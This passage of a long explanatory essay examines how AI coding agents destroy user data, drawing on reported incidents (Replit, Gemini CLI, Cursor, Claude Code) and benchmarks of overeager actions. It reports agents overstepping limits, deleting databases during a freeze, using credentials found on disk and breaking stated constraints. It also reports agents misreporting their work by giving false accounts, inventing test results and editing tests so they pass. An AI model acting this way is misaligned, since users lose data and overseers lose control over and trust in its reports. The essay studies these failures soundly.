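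A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness may summarise or drop older messages, and the agent can lose instructions. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. The agent may have lost those instructions, but it could also have remembered them and still run `terraform destroy` if it believed the state file listed only duplicates. Forgetting can't explain the Kimi K3 run in which the model called a rule a "hard constraint" and then worked around it. That looks like bad judgement, or training strong enough to override the rule.

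Poor judgement also seems to have contributed to the deletion at DataTalks.Club. The agent had the information it needed, because it had unpacked the archive itself, but it didn't connect the new state file with what `destroy` would now delete. Grigorev missed the connection too, though he says that if he had done the work by hand, he would have known what he was unpacking and avoided the mistake.

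These explanations can all be partly right. I suspect that missing information is the immediate cause in most of the documented cases, and that training helps explain why agents so seldom stop to collect it. The GitLab incident shows that the mistake can happen without that kind of training. To separate the explanations properly, someone would have to give agents the same obstacle many times and change one factor at a time.

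### What an agent's confession is worth

After an agent destroys data, users often ask it why, and its answer can sound like a full admission. Such answers, including the PocketOS agent's explanation, are poor evidence of the cause.

When an agent explains what it did, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, including the commands, the bad result and the user's angry question. The model may be able to read its earlier reasoning if the harness has kept it, but it has no record of the computation that led it to choose one command over another. An outsider with the same log could write a similar explanation. A question such as "Why did you ignore my rules?" also makes a sycophantic answer more likely, because it presupposes that the agent ignored them.

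The more basic problem is that the confession would probably read much the same whichever explanation was true. The agent could write that it should have checked first whether it never knew the database was live, had lost the instruction, or had disregarded it. The confession is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

A confession can still be useful as a lead, because the user can check the log for the command and path the agent names. Reasons the agent gave before acting are somewhat better evidence than reasons it gives afterwards, because they were part of the text from which it generated the command and the outcome can't have shaped them. Even then, the exact wording matters. In his post, Grigorev quotes the agent as saying that it could not do the deletion and that Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. In the Rootly interview, he reports it as saying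 that deleting the resources one by one was boring. The two accounts differ on whether the agent was facing an obstacle or taking a shortcut.

GitLab's engineers investigated their own mistake by repeatedly asking "why". An engineer had deleted the wrong folder while trying to rebuild the standby, which needed rebuilding because replication had stopped under heavy load. Part of that load came from a job deleting an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. Tracing these causes took server records and several people's knowledge, most of which the engineer who ran the command could not have supplied.

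## What the user's request authorises

Whether Kiro overstepped or did as it was told depends on whether the engineers had meant to let it delete an environment. Its broad permissions don't show whether they had.

### Ability, access and permission

An agent's tools and training determine what it can do, such as running git or writing a script. The machine's settings and the available credentials determine what the agent can access. Its authorised scope is usually narrower than either. It includes only the actions a reasonable user would understand their request to permit.

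Suppose the programmer asks an agent to repair the date filter and publish the repair on the team's server:

| Action | Can the agent do it? | Do the available credentials allow it? | Did she mean to permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the filter's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete `notes.md` to unblock a pull | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish the repair with her own login, which has expired | Yes | No | Yes |
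| Publish it with a colleague's login found on the disk | Yes | Yes | No |

The expired login blocks a task she did authorise. An agent may wrongly treat permission to do the task as permission to use any means. In one run that Qu and colleagues describe, a user asked Claude Code to deploy a service to staging. The agent searched the user's command history for a database password the user had never offered, wrote it into a settings file and deployed the service.

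A request usually authorises steps that it doesn't mention. A programmer who asks for a bug fix expects the agent to read the code, run the tests and perhaps create a temporary file. But the wording of a request can also cover actions the user didn't mean to authorise. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

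Users can authorise more actions as the work proceeds, but not every remark does so. Anthropic's classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. It is also meant to apply approval of one action to that action only, but it sometimes fails to do this.

### The formal definition

The definition of an overeager action given earlier in words has a formal version. Qu and colleagues write it, with slightly different notation, as:

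`Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (ΔΣ_write(op) ≠ ∅ ∨ ΔΣ_read(op) ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)`

*op* is a single operation, and *A* is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Σ is the state of the environment, including its files, running processes, network connections and git objects. ΔΣ_write(op) is what the operation changes, ΔΣ_read(op) is what it reads, and *R_sensitive* is a predefined list of sensitive places.

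In the five-file project, listing the folder's contents can't be overeager, because it changes nothing and reads nothing sensitive. Printing `.env` is overeager if the task doesn't require the passwords in it. Running `git clean -fd` is overeager unless the request covers deleting `notes.md`.

The formula doesn't require harm, so an unwanted temporary file counts just as a lost database does. It doesn't require intention either, so it also covers many slips, such as the command that deleted a home directory through a stray `~/`. The agent probably never meant to touch that directory. To cover only deliberate overreach, the formula would also have to require that the agent intended the change.

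Deciding what belongs in *A* is harder. Anthropic's classifier starts by treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Taken literally, this would forbid most of an agent's work, since the agent chooses nearly every command. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions, such as editing files inside the project, installing packages the project already lists and pushing to the session's own branch. Qu and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the boundary in advance in their test cases.

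### A benchmark of 500 harmless requests

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios, each with a request, a folder of files and some traps, which are specific actions outside the authorised scope. In the clean-up task described earlier, deleting the obvious rubbish counts towards success, but deleting `.env.old` is a trap. Agents in three of the four harnesses tested deleted it.

The team included a scenario only if an agent could complete the task without triggering any trap. They also ran a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent on each scenario, and required the cautious agent to trigger fewer traps than the overeager one.

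The benchmark covers about 7,500 runs of six models in four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands), with 15 combinations of model and harness. The team recorded shell commands and built-in tool calls, compared the folder before and after each run, and used fixed rules to decide whether the agent had triggered a trap. Approval prompts were off in every run, so the results describe unsupervised agents.

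#### Stating the scope in the prompt

In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair were identical, except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent". They ran all of them in Claude Code:

| Model | Overeager runs with the scope stated | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

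The differences are statistically significant for all three models. They also show that a test that spells out the boundary mostly measures whether the agent can follow a notice. GLM-4.6 would have scored perfectly on that test, yet it overstepped the boundary in about one run in six when the notice was missing.

The effect nearly disappeared in the full set of 500 scenarios, which varied in five features at once, including prompt style and the number of distracting files. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. Chance could easily produce a gap of 2.6 points in samples of this size.

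Qu and colleagues regard the larger effect as an upper bound, because they chose the 76 pairs by hand. The rates in that set were also unstable. Without the scope statement, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. A scope statement probably helps when it describes a task's particular danger, but these results don't show that it makes much difference in general.

An explicit boundary may not stop an agent from deleting data. In one OpenHands run with GLM-4.6, the scenario marked what was out of scope, and a README in the `legacy` folder said not to delete the folder. The agent deleted it anyway, on the grounds that its contents were temporary leftovers. They included a database script that the owner needed for legal compliance.

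#### Differences between harnesses

The harness made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its tendency to ask before continuing. But they had switched off its confirmation setting, so any such tendency must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from its instructions to the model. Averaged over models, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, against 69.9% for Claude Code, so its low rate wasn't the result of doing less work.

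The 27.7% figure may be based on fewer runs than the 500 the paper reports. In 500 runs, it would mean that nearly 140 were overeager. Each sprung trap adds 1 to 8 points to a severity score, and the published total for this combination is 173. The 14 most serious traps account for 112 of those points. That leaves 61 points for the other 120 or so overeager runs, which is too few because each must have added at least one point. About 160 runs would fit the published figures better. Even with that few runs, the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands would be far too large to attribute to chance.

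#### How much of this is deletion

Most of the overeager actions in the benchmark destroyed nothing. The paper's rates by category, from a repeat of the experiment, imply that Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 62 of 500 runs. Only two of those runs were in the clean-up category, and none were in the data-destruction category. Exposing personal data, weakening security checks and changing settings were all more common.

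OpenHands does worse on deletion than its overall score suggests. In the same repeat, it overstepped in 20% of runs on clean-up scenarios, compared with 8% for Claude Code and 36% for Gemini CLI. The set has only 25 clean-up scenarios, so these rates don't establish a ranking. Still, the overall rate is a poor basis for choosing a harness if the concern is lost files.

The scoring also exaggerates the problem somewhat. Two people reviewed 50 runs and upheld 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged, a precision of 0.76. They found none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms were in a category about race conditions, where an empty folder could trigger a faulty rule. That category accounts for about 11 of the 62 overeager runs just mentioned.

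The set includes Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but not the newer GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 models involved in the summer's incidents.

### SNARE and the reversed ranking

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted its test to each agent, because a fixed set of scenarios may be too easy for one agent and too hard for another. The test drew on 1,000 prepared scenarios in 24 categories, with five ways of expressing the user's wishes, from explicit permission to explicit refusal. After each batch of runs, the program updated its estimate of how often each kind of scenario caused overreach, and it chose more of the kinds that caused it most often for the next batch. It also ran at least 15 scenarios in every category to keep them all in the test.

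Across 10,000 runs, with four harnesses and five models, 19.51% counted as overeager. The rate was 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI and 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands, the lowest and highest of the 20 combinations. The results for Sonnet 4.6 can be set beside those from the earlier benchmark:

| Harness | Earlier benchmark | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
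| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands moved from the lowest failure rate to the highest. A change in the scoring may explain much of this. SNARE counts a run as a failure if the agent springs a trap or if the folder ends up with a file added or removed, even if the user would have been happy with the change. A harness that tends to leave working files behind would score much worse under this rule. The paper doesn't report how many of OpenHands' failures came from file changes alone, so this explanation is a guess.

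There is other evidence that the rule flags runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. The paper lists 26 scenarios that triggered the rule in nearly every combination that ran them. Two of these gave explicit permission, yet the rule counted all 19 combinations as overeager. It is more likely that the scoring was wrong than that every agent exceeded explicit permission.

SNARE also added one or two nudges to each scenario, such as an urgent deadline or a claim that the request came from a senior executive. One version ended the request with "Feel free to clean up anything else". The test is supposed to measure what agents do without permission, and that sentence arguably gives them permission. An agent that then deletes an old backup has still been careless, but it is much less clear whether it went beyond what the user authorised.

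Qu and colleagues state that their figures measure how often SNARE can elicit overreach, and that measuring how often it happens in ordinary use takes evidence from real sessions. Results from both benchmarks show that the harness matters. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the language model for 21%, and particular pairings of the two for the rest. The benchmarks' results conflict completely on which harness is safest, so the ranking is unsettled.

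### Small changes in wording

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmless requests that lead agents to do serious damage. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, so they have the same kind of access as a coding agent with a terminal.

One study started with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of agents that operate a computer. For each task, a language model proposed a harm that could plausibly occur and slightly reworded the request to make that harm more likely. Other models checked that the new wording was still realistic and harmless. The agent then attempted the task. If nothing went wrong, a program revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times.

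The main analysis of Claude Haiku 4.5 included only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The search still found a harmful result for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks using several applications. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 had higher rates, 85.0% and 86.7%, but Jones and colleagues tested it on a smaller random sample that they hadn't filtered this way. About 15% of the Opus attempts led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical. Human reviewers upheld 79.5% of the harms the judge reported.

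In one case, the user wanted an account with limited rights on a server. The agent enabled password logins for the whole machine, which made it easier to attack. Vague requests to clean something up repeatedly led agents to delete too much. Jones and colleagues conclude that the agents do not reliably preserve data when the request doesn't tell them to.

These rates reflect everyday use even less than SNARE's do, because a program had up to ten attempts to find a bad wording. They show that a small change in wording can make most of these ordinary requests dangerous, and that a user would have trouble recognising the dangerous versions. They don't measure how often users write one by accident.

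### "Don't commit" and git restore

The Cursor user who lost new bibliography entries to `git restore` had given the agent an instruction about the file containing them. In the post *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, the user gives the instruction as "Don't commit (some files)".

The agent obeyed the literal instruction, which forbade only committing the file. But people usually hold a file back from a commit because it is unfinished or private, and both are reasons to keep it. The user's request therefore authorised the agent to leave the file alone or, if it was already staged, to run `git restore --staged`, which takes a file out of the next commit and leaves the edits on disk. It did not authorise plain `git restore`, because that destroys the work the user was holding back.

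The two commands differ by one option, so the agent may have left it out. It may also have picked up the command from the user's message, which included the output of `git status`. When a project has modified files, that output normally includes a hint to use `git restore` to discard changes. An agent trying to remove the files from the list of changes could have followed that hint.

The command was a slip if the agent meant to unstage the file, and deliberate overreach if it meant to discard the edits so that nothing would be left to commit. The post doesn't include the agent's reasoning, but the formal definition gives the same result in both cases because the command changed a file and was outside *A*. This is a strength of the definition, since an outsider can apply it without knowing the agent's intent.

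The user proposed that the agent skip such files and ask before running any command that would discard uncommitted changes. Cursor suggested committing or stashing changes before giving the agent git-related work. Stashing would have worked, but committing was odd advice for files the user wanted to keep out of a commit.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

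Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He had also declared what Fortune calls a "code and action freeze".

Like "don't commit", the instruction in The Register's account doesn't literally rule out the destructive action, because deleting a database isn't a change to code. But the freeze also covered actions, so the deletion was outside the authorised scope on any reasonable reading. This makes the case easier to judge than the git one.

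When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned no results. Such after-the-fact explanations are weak evidence of the cause. The agent may have taken the empty results to mean that the database contained nothing worth keeping, but it had no authority to act on that belief. A freeze forbids deleting even an empty database, so the agent does not have to judge what is valuable.

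The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. The agent could still reach the live data and run destructive commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them. These measures reduce the damage when the agent misunderstands an instruction by limiting what it can reach and do, but they don't make it better at understanding instructions.

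Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to have believed the agent. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

### Vague requests and shared blame

The Stack's point can be extended into a more general complaint that users write loose instructions, connect agents to live data, don't read the documentation and then blame the tool. Some of this is fair, but much of it concerns what the agent could access, not what the user authorised it to do. A user who gives an agent the password to a live database may share the blame for its loss without having authorised the deletion, just as someone who leaves a house unlocked has been careless but hasn't authorised a theft.

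The complaint is stronger when it is about the wording of the prompt. Adding a sentence takes almost no effort, and in the 76 paired scenarios, stating the scope prevented most of the overreach. An explicit rule also helped in the locked-file experiment, though Kimi K3 still broke it in some runs. Cursor suggested a rule against destructive git commands to the user who lost the bibliography entries, but warned that it was "not a guarantee".

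The main reply, from Jones and colleagues, is that a user would have to list every relevant constraint and expectation to specify a task fully, which is impossible in practice and would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. The bibliography case supports them. The user stated a prohibition, but the agent destroyed the file with `git restore`, which the prohibition didn't mention. If the user had ruled that out too, the agent could have done the same damage with `git checkout`, `git reset --hard` or an ordinary copy command, and a user is unlikely to predict which one an agent will choose.

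Instead of listing every prohibition, users can state what the agent may change, such as "edit only `filters.py`", or give a general rule, such as "don't delete or overwrite anything that git can't restore". The narrow permission is too strict if the repair needs a second file. The general rule works only if the agent checks what git can restore, and Lemkin's freeze shows that an agent can break even a very broad rule.

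The agent is usually in a better position than the user to prevent data loss, because it knows which command it is about to run, which the user often doesn't, and it can ask the user first. An agent should therefore have more freedom to interpret a vague request when its guess is easy to reverse. If a user asks it to clean up old branches, it can reasonably delete a local branch whose commits are already on the server, but not branches on the server itself, because colleagues may depend on them.

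If a user writes "delete everything in `data` and start again", she has authorised the deletion of every file in `data`, and losing one she forgot was there is her fault. A careful agent might mention the file first, but one that carried out the instruction without doing so would not be overeager.

The `.env.old` case is harder because the user asked for a tidy folder and the file's name suggests that it is out of date. A human assistant might have deleted it too. Qu and colleagues place the deletion outside the authorised scope. The wording of the request doesn't settle the matter, but their judgement seems right because the file held the only copy of live credentials, and the agent could have looked inside or asked before deleting it.

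## How files are destroyed without anyone noticing

The user who asked for a tidy folder might not have found out that `.env.old` was gone, in which case she couldn't have objected. An agent can destroy a file silently, meaning that the loss doesn't show up in any of the places a programmer normally checks: the command's output, the task's tests and the agent's report.

A silent loss can sometimes be reversed. If an agent stashes a programmer's work without telling her, she can restore it with one command once she knows. But most means of recovery expire, and she won't look for a file in time if she doesn't know it is missing.

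### A clean diff and a passing test run

Suppose the programmer has also started work on refunds. She has made a new folder, `tests/refunds`, which holds one test and `cases.csv`, a list of 300 examples. She typed the examples in from customers' letters and then shredded the letters. She hasn't added the folder to git. The test fails because she hasn't written the refunds code yet. She asks an agent to repair the date filter and get the tests passing.

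Two of the project's 42 tests fail at the start, one for the date filter and one for refunds. The agent corrects three lines of the filter, which leaves one failure. It finds that the refund test calls a function that doesn't exist, assumes its folder is left over from an abandoned experiment, and deletes the folder with `rm -r tests/refunds`.

| Check | Just before the deletion | Just after it |
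|---|---|---|
| `git diff` | Three changed lines in the filter | The same three lines |
| `git status` | The filter as modified, `tests/refunds/` as untracked | The filter as modified |
| Test run | 41 passed, 1 failed | 41 passed |

The agent reports that it has fixed the date filter and that all tests pass, and both statements are true. The only clues are that the number of tests has fallen from 42 to 41 and that an untracked folder is no longer listed. The programmer would notice either one only if she remembered the earlier output. If she had committed the folder, `git diff` would have shown both files as deleted.

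### What each check can miss

On Linux and macOS, `rm`, `mv` and `cp` normally print nothing when they succeed. The agent receives empty output and an exit code of 0, which signals success. It gets the same result whether it has deleted a stray log or the only copy of `cases.csv`. Adding `2>/dev/null` to a command hides its error messages, and adding `|| true` makes the line return 0 even if the command fails.

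Scripts can also destroy files without anyone noticing. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's Antigravity reported that the Undo button did not restore them. The user asked Google to make the agent read each file completely before opening it for writing, which suggests that the script had opened the files first. Python empties a file as soon as it opens it in the usual writing mode, so a script that reads the file afterwards gets no text, writes none back, and finishes without an error. The user also asked for a check that builds take place after the last change to the source. A build that succeeded before that change doesn't show that the files are intact.

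By default, `git diff` compares the working tree with the staging area, so it omits untracked files. `git status` lists untracked files only while they exist, so neither command shows that one was deleted. Discarded edits also disappear from the diff. When Cursor's agent ran `git restore` on the bibliography file, the file matched git's copy again, so `git diff` showed no changes to it. A reviewer may take the shorter diff as a sign of careful work.

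Tests can pass because an agent has deleted the code that was failing. Zhong and colleagues point out that a user may not notice the deletion if the errors disappear with it. In other reports they collected, agents changed the expected results in a test instead of fixing the program. Tests rarely check for design notes, raw data or local settings, so losing those files usually causes no failure.

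The agent's report may omit a deletion because the model writes the report from the conversation. If a command caused no error, little in the conversation marks it as important, and in a long session the harness may have replaced that part of the conversation with a summary. Zhong and colleagues cite an agent that claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The agent may have had no output suggesting otherwise, so the team built an experimental filesystem that shows agents what each command changed.

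Sometimes a failed test exposes the loss. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the author had told Claude Code to remove a file completely from a project's git history. The agent made a backup branch first, but the tool it chose rewrote every branch, including the backup. The next test run failed because Go, the project's language, could no longer find the main module. The agent then found that both branches pointed to the same commit, and it told the author before doing anything else. The tests would probably have passed if the missing files had been notes.

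### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Data loss can also begin when a step fails and the agent treats it as done. The best-known case involves Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, and the AI Incident Database dates it to 21 July 2025. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* identifies the user as Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, who called himself a curious product manager and not a developer. He had asked the agent to move the files from a folder of coding experiments into a new one.

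According to Gupta, the agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it ran `mkdir` to create a new folder beside the old one and `move` to transfer the files. It later looked for the new folder and couldn't find it. The agent told him that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that it had wrongly assumed the moves had succeeded.

The published evidence doesn't establish how the files were lost. Gupta concluded that each `move` had renamed a file to the missing folder's name and overwritten the one before, so that only the last file survived, as with the missing `archive` folder described earlier. His explanation is doubtful, partly because he wrote it with an AI's help and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line. The Windows `move` command also normally won't move several files to one destination that isn't a folder. If the files had overwritten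 each other, one file with the folder's name should have remained, but the output he published apparently shows none.

The agent's mistake was to start moving the files without checking that the new folder existed, since the move was safe only if it did. Listing the parent folder would have shown whether the new folder was there, although the agent said that its security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project.

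This loss went unnoticed for only a few commands, because the agent looked for the files and then reported that it had failed "completely and catastrophically". If Gupta had asked it only to clear out the old folder, it would have had no reason to look for the new one, and the empty old folder would have looked like success.

### A stash in the middle of a Cursor session

The agent doesn't have to run the destructive command itself. *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Razumovskiy, 2026) describes a session of about two and a half hours in which Cursor's agent had changed dozens of files. At 22:05:10 on 28 March, something ran `git stash`, which removed uncommitted changes to 45 files. The reflog shows a reset one second later, but a single command probably accounts for both, because a plain `git stash` performs such a reset itself and the reflog attributes this one to "git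 stash".

The editor's git extension, which checked the project about every five seconds, found modified files at 22:05:07 and none at 22:05:12. At the time, the agent was only reading code to find out why a plot was missing. The extension's log had no record of a stash or reset, and Razumovskiy found no mention of either in Cursor's other logs.

The agent kept working on the older versions of the files. The harness had summarised the conversation, so the agent no longer had a full record of its earlier edits to compare with the files. Each new edit made the loss harder to repair, because it could conflict with the stashed version of the same lines. The project's reflog shows an ordinary commit at 23:23 and another called "stash defence" at 00:10, which suggests Razumovskiy discovered the stash about two hours after the event.

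Somebody later dropped the stash, but `git fsck` still found its commit. With git's default settings, the commit would have become eligible for deletion on 11 April, two weeks after git created it.

Cursor's staff replied that its checkpoints don't work this way because they are separate from git. They thought an internal operation had run the git commands without the user's approval, and called this a known kind of bug, but they had not found the trigger. If they are right, the harness removed the work, and the model contributed to the damage only by continuing to build on the wrong files.

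### Discovery after the recovery period

People notice a loss sooner when they use the file often. Someone may notice a missing `.env` file within minutes because the application fails to start, while the loss of last year's research data may go unnoticed until a reviewer asks a question.

Suppose the programmer returns to the refunds work three weeks after the agent deleted `tests/refunds`. Git never had a copy. If her backup program keeps each nightly copy for 14 days, the last one containing the folder expired a week ago. If she had noticed the morning after the deletion, she could have recovered everything except the changes made on the day the folder was deleted.

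After a file is overwritten, the backup program copies the damaged version. If a script empties `cases.csv` on Monday, that night's backup contains an empty file. If the program keeps only the last 14 nightly copies, all of them are empty after 14 nights, even though the program reported a successful backup each time.

Some recovery periods are much shorter. Railway allows 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, so if an agent deletes one on a Friday evening, that period will have ended by the time anyone returns to work on Monday.

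### What 290 public reports can show

Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, is the best available evidence on how often agents and users notice this kind of harm. Of these reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

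They classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated a route of attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They worked out their categories by analysing 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the team reviewed its labels.

The figures on consequences cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row in the table also excludes reports that lacked the relevant information, so the percentages are based on different numbers of reports.

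| | Share of reports where this was known |
|---|---|
| **Agent's reaction** | |
| Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| Recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| Gave a false account | 11% |
| **User's awareness** | |
| Noticed immediately | 83% |
| Noticed later | 10% |
| Remained unaware | 8% |
| **Recovery** | |
| Easy | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
| Impossible for some of the data | 17% |
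| Impossible for all of the data | 23% |

The false accounts included invented test results and recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, though a model can produce a false statement without intending to deceive.

In most of the reports the user noticed even if the agent didn't, so the 68% is not a rate of silent loss. It also covers leaked secrets, not just damaged files. Nearly a quarter of the 207 reports are exploits, and an agent misled by an attacker would probably carry on as normal. The rate for accidental deletions alone could be higher or lower.

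The 8% who remained unaware are even less informative about lost files. Security researchers reported these cases, which typically involved passwords or keys that an agent had sent to someone else. The 10% who noticed later are more relevant because they include people whose code had disappeared along with its errors.

There is also a strong selection bias, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. Suppose agents cause 1,000 losses, of which users notice 400 at once, 100 later and 500 never. If everyone who notices a loss reports it, 80% of the reports will describe immediate discovery, although the true share is 40%. The 83% in the study is therefore compatible with many unnoticed losses or very few.

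Selection probably biases the recovery figures in the opposite direction, because a programmer who gets a file back with one git command has little reason to write about it. Among agents' mistakes in general, the share that leaves data unrecoverable is likely lower than the 40% found in these cases.

### Deletions that task scores miss

Controlled tests don't depend on someone noticing and reporting a loss, because the researchers know what was in the folder at the start. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks from 115 real code repositories. They argue that existing benchmarks score the finished task and so miss damage that agents do along the way.

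To find unrequested deletions, they compare a list of the files present before the run with the files that remain afterwards. The run counts as a violation if any original file is missing and the task didn't require its deletion. The same comparison would have revealed the deletion of `tests/refunds`, provided the first list included untracked files.

When agents had only to write code, unrequested deletions occurred in at most 0.5% of runs for any combination of agent and model. They were far more common in file-management tasks, which asked the agent to delete a particular file, find and remove a file that didn't belong, or move a function from one file to another. The table gives the rates for OpenHands and smolagents, another open-source agent:

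| Model | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-Coder-30B | 17.5% | 8.5% |

OpenHands with GPT-5 deleted files without being asked in 16.5% of its file-management runs and failed the task in 8.5%. Even if every failed run included an unrequested deletion, the agent still completed the task and deleted a file it shouldn't have in at least 8% of runs. A benchmark that checked only whether the task was completed would have recorded those runs as successes. The other five combinations failed more often than they deleted files, so the same subtraction gives no minimum for them.

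This estimate relies on a language model's judgement of whether the agent met the objective. The tested models are also old by late 2026, and tasks about deleting and moving files give an agent more chances to delete the wrong file than most programming tasks do. All the files came from public projects, so the runs destroyed nothing permanently.

Comparing lists of file names also would not reveal that an agent had emptied `cases.csv`, or deleted it and created a new file with the same name, because the list would stay the same. Do and colleagues separately measure unrequested changes to existing files, which covers many of these cases.

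### A loss blamed on the wrong program

When a user does notice that files have vanished, the agent may not be responsible, though it is an obvious suspect. On 29 March 2026, the day after the Cursor stash, mthwsjc_ (2026) shared a GitHub report on the programmers' forum Hacker News under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*. According to the report, Claude Code fetched the server's version of a project every ten minutes and reset the local folder to match it, destroying any uncommitted changes to tracked files.

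The evidence looked strong. The reflog contained more than 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals. Anyone could change a file, wait for the timer and see the change disappear. Lock files appeared inside `.git` at each reset, and Claude Code seemed to be the only program using the folder. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated the accusation as fact one day after it appeared and called the evidence thorough.

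A commenter called Jarred replied that he had investigated and found no code in Claude Code to run this command. He suggested that the user had probably asked Claude to schedule a recurring task, but this was also wrong. The user who filed the GitHub report eventually traced the resets to a tool he had built and was running on the same machine for testing. When its settings pointed to a local folder, the tool reset that folder each time it checked the server.

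Most of the original evidence was sound, but it showed only that something was resetting the folder on a timer. The reflog doesn't record which program started git. The case against Claude Code depended on process monitoring, which had found no separate git process around the time of the resets. Another commenter, kccqzy, objected that the monitor checked only every 0.1 seconds and that a git command can start and finish between checks. He proposed replacing `git` with a small wrapper that logs every call before passing it on. If the author's tool called git in the ordinary way, the wrapper would have logged each reset and could also have logged which program requested it.

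Some users never find out what deleted their files. *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* describes a user who lost a repository and the contents of its parent folder, cloned the repository again, and lost everything a second time shortly after asking Cursor to help with a build problem. The user couldn't tell whether a clean-up command run by the agent or a fault in macOS had deleted the files. The timing is only weak evidence that the agent did it, because the user was working in Cursor for much of the time anyway. A session log containing the deletion command would be much better evidence. Public collections of such reports, including the one that Zhong and colleagues studied, may include some losses that an agent didn't cause.

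## How often agents cause permanent loss

Public reports of lost files can't establish how often coding agents destroy data, even if every report is accurate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a loss. Fifty losses would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but very few in 100 million.

To estimate how often agents cause permanent loss, a researcher needs to count all sessions, including uneventful ones, and apply the same definition of loss to each. She also needs to check for losses that nobody noticed, such as by comparing the files before and after each session. The sessions should resemble ordinary work, or the rate will apply only to the test.

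Neither the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected nor incident databases include the total number of sessions. The OECD's incident database entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* records the July deletions in Codex but not how many people used Codex safely that month. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare. If OpenAI's "handful" of cases means five, the rate would be 1 in 20,000 over 100,000 full-access sessions, or 1 in 2 million over 10 million. Controlled benchmarks have a known number of runs, but their tasks can be unrepresentative. Qu and colleagues, for example, designed theirs to tempt the agent.

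### 20,574 sessions from real projects

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the rate in ordinary use. It analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Most sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with agents as files in the project folder. Some developers then publish these files on GitHub. The other sessions came from SWE-chat, the collection that Lim and Neo also used. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and 8,300 in a command-line agent such as Claude Code.

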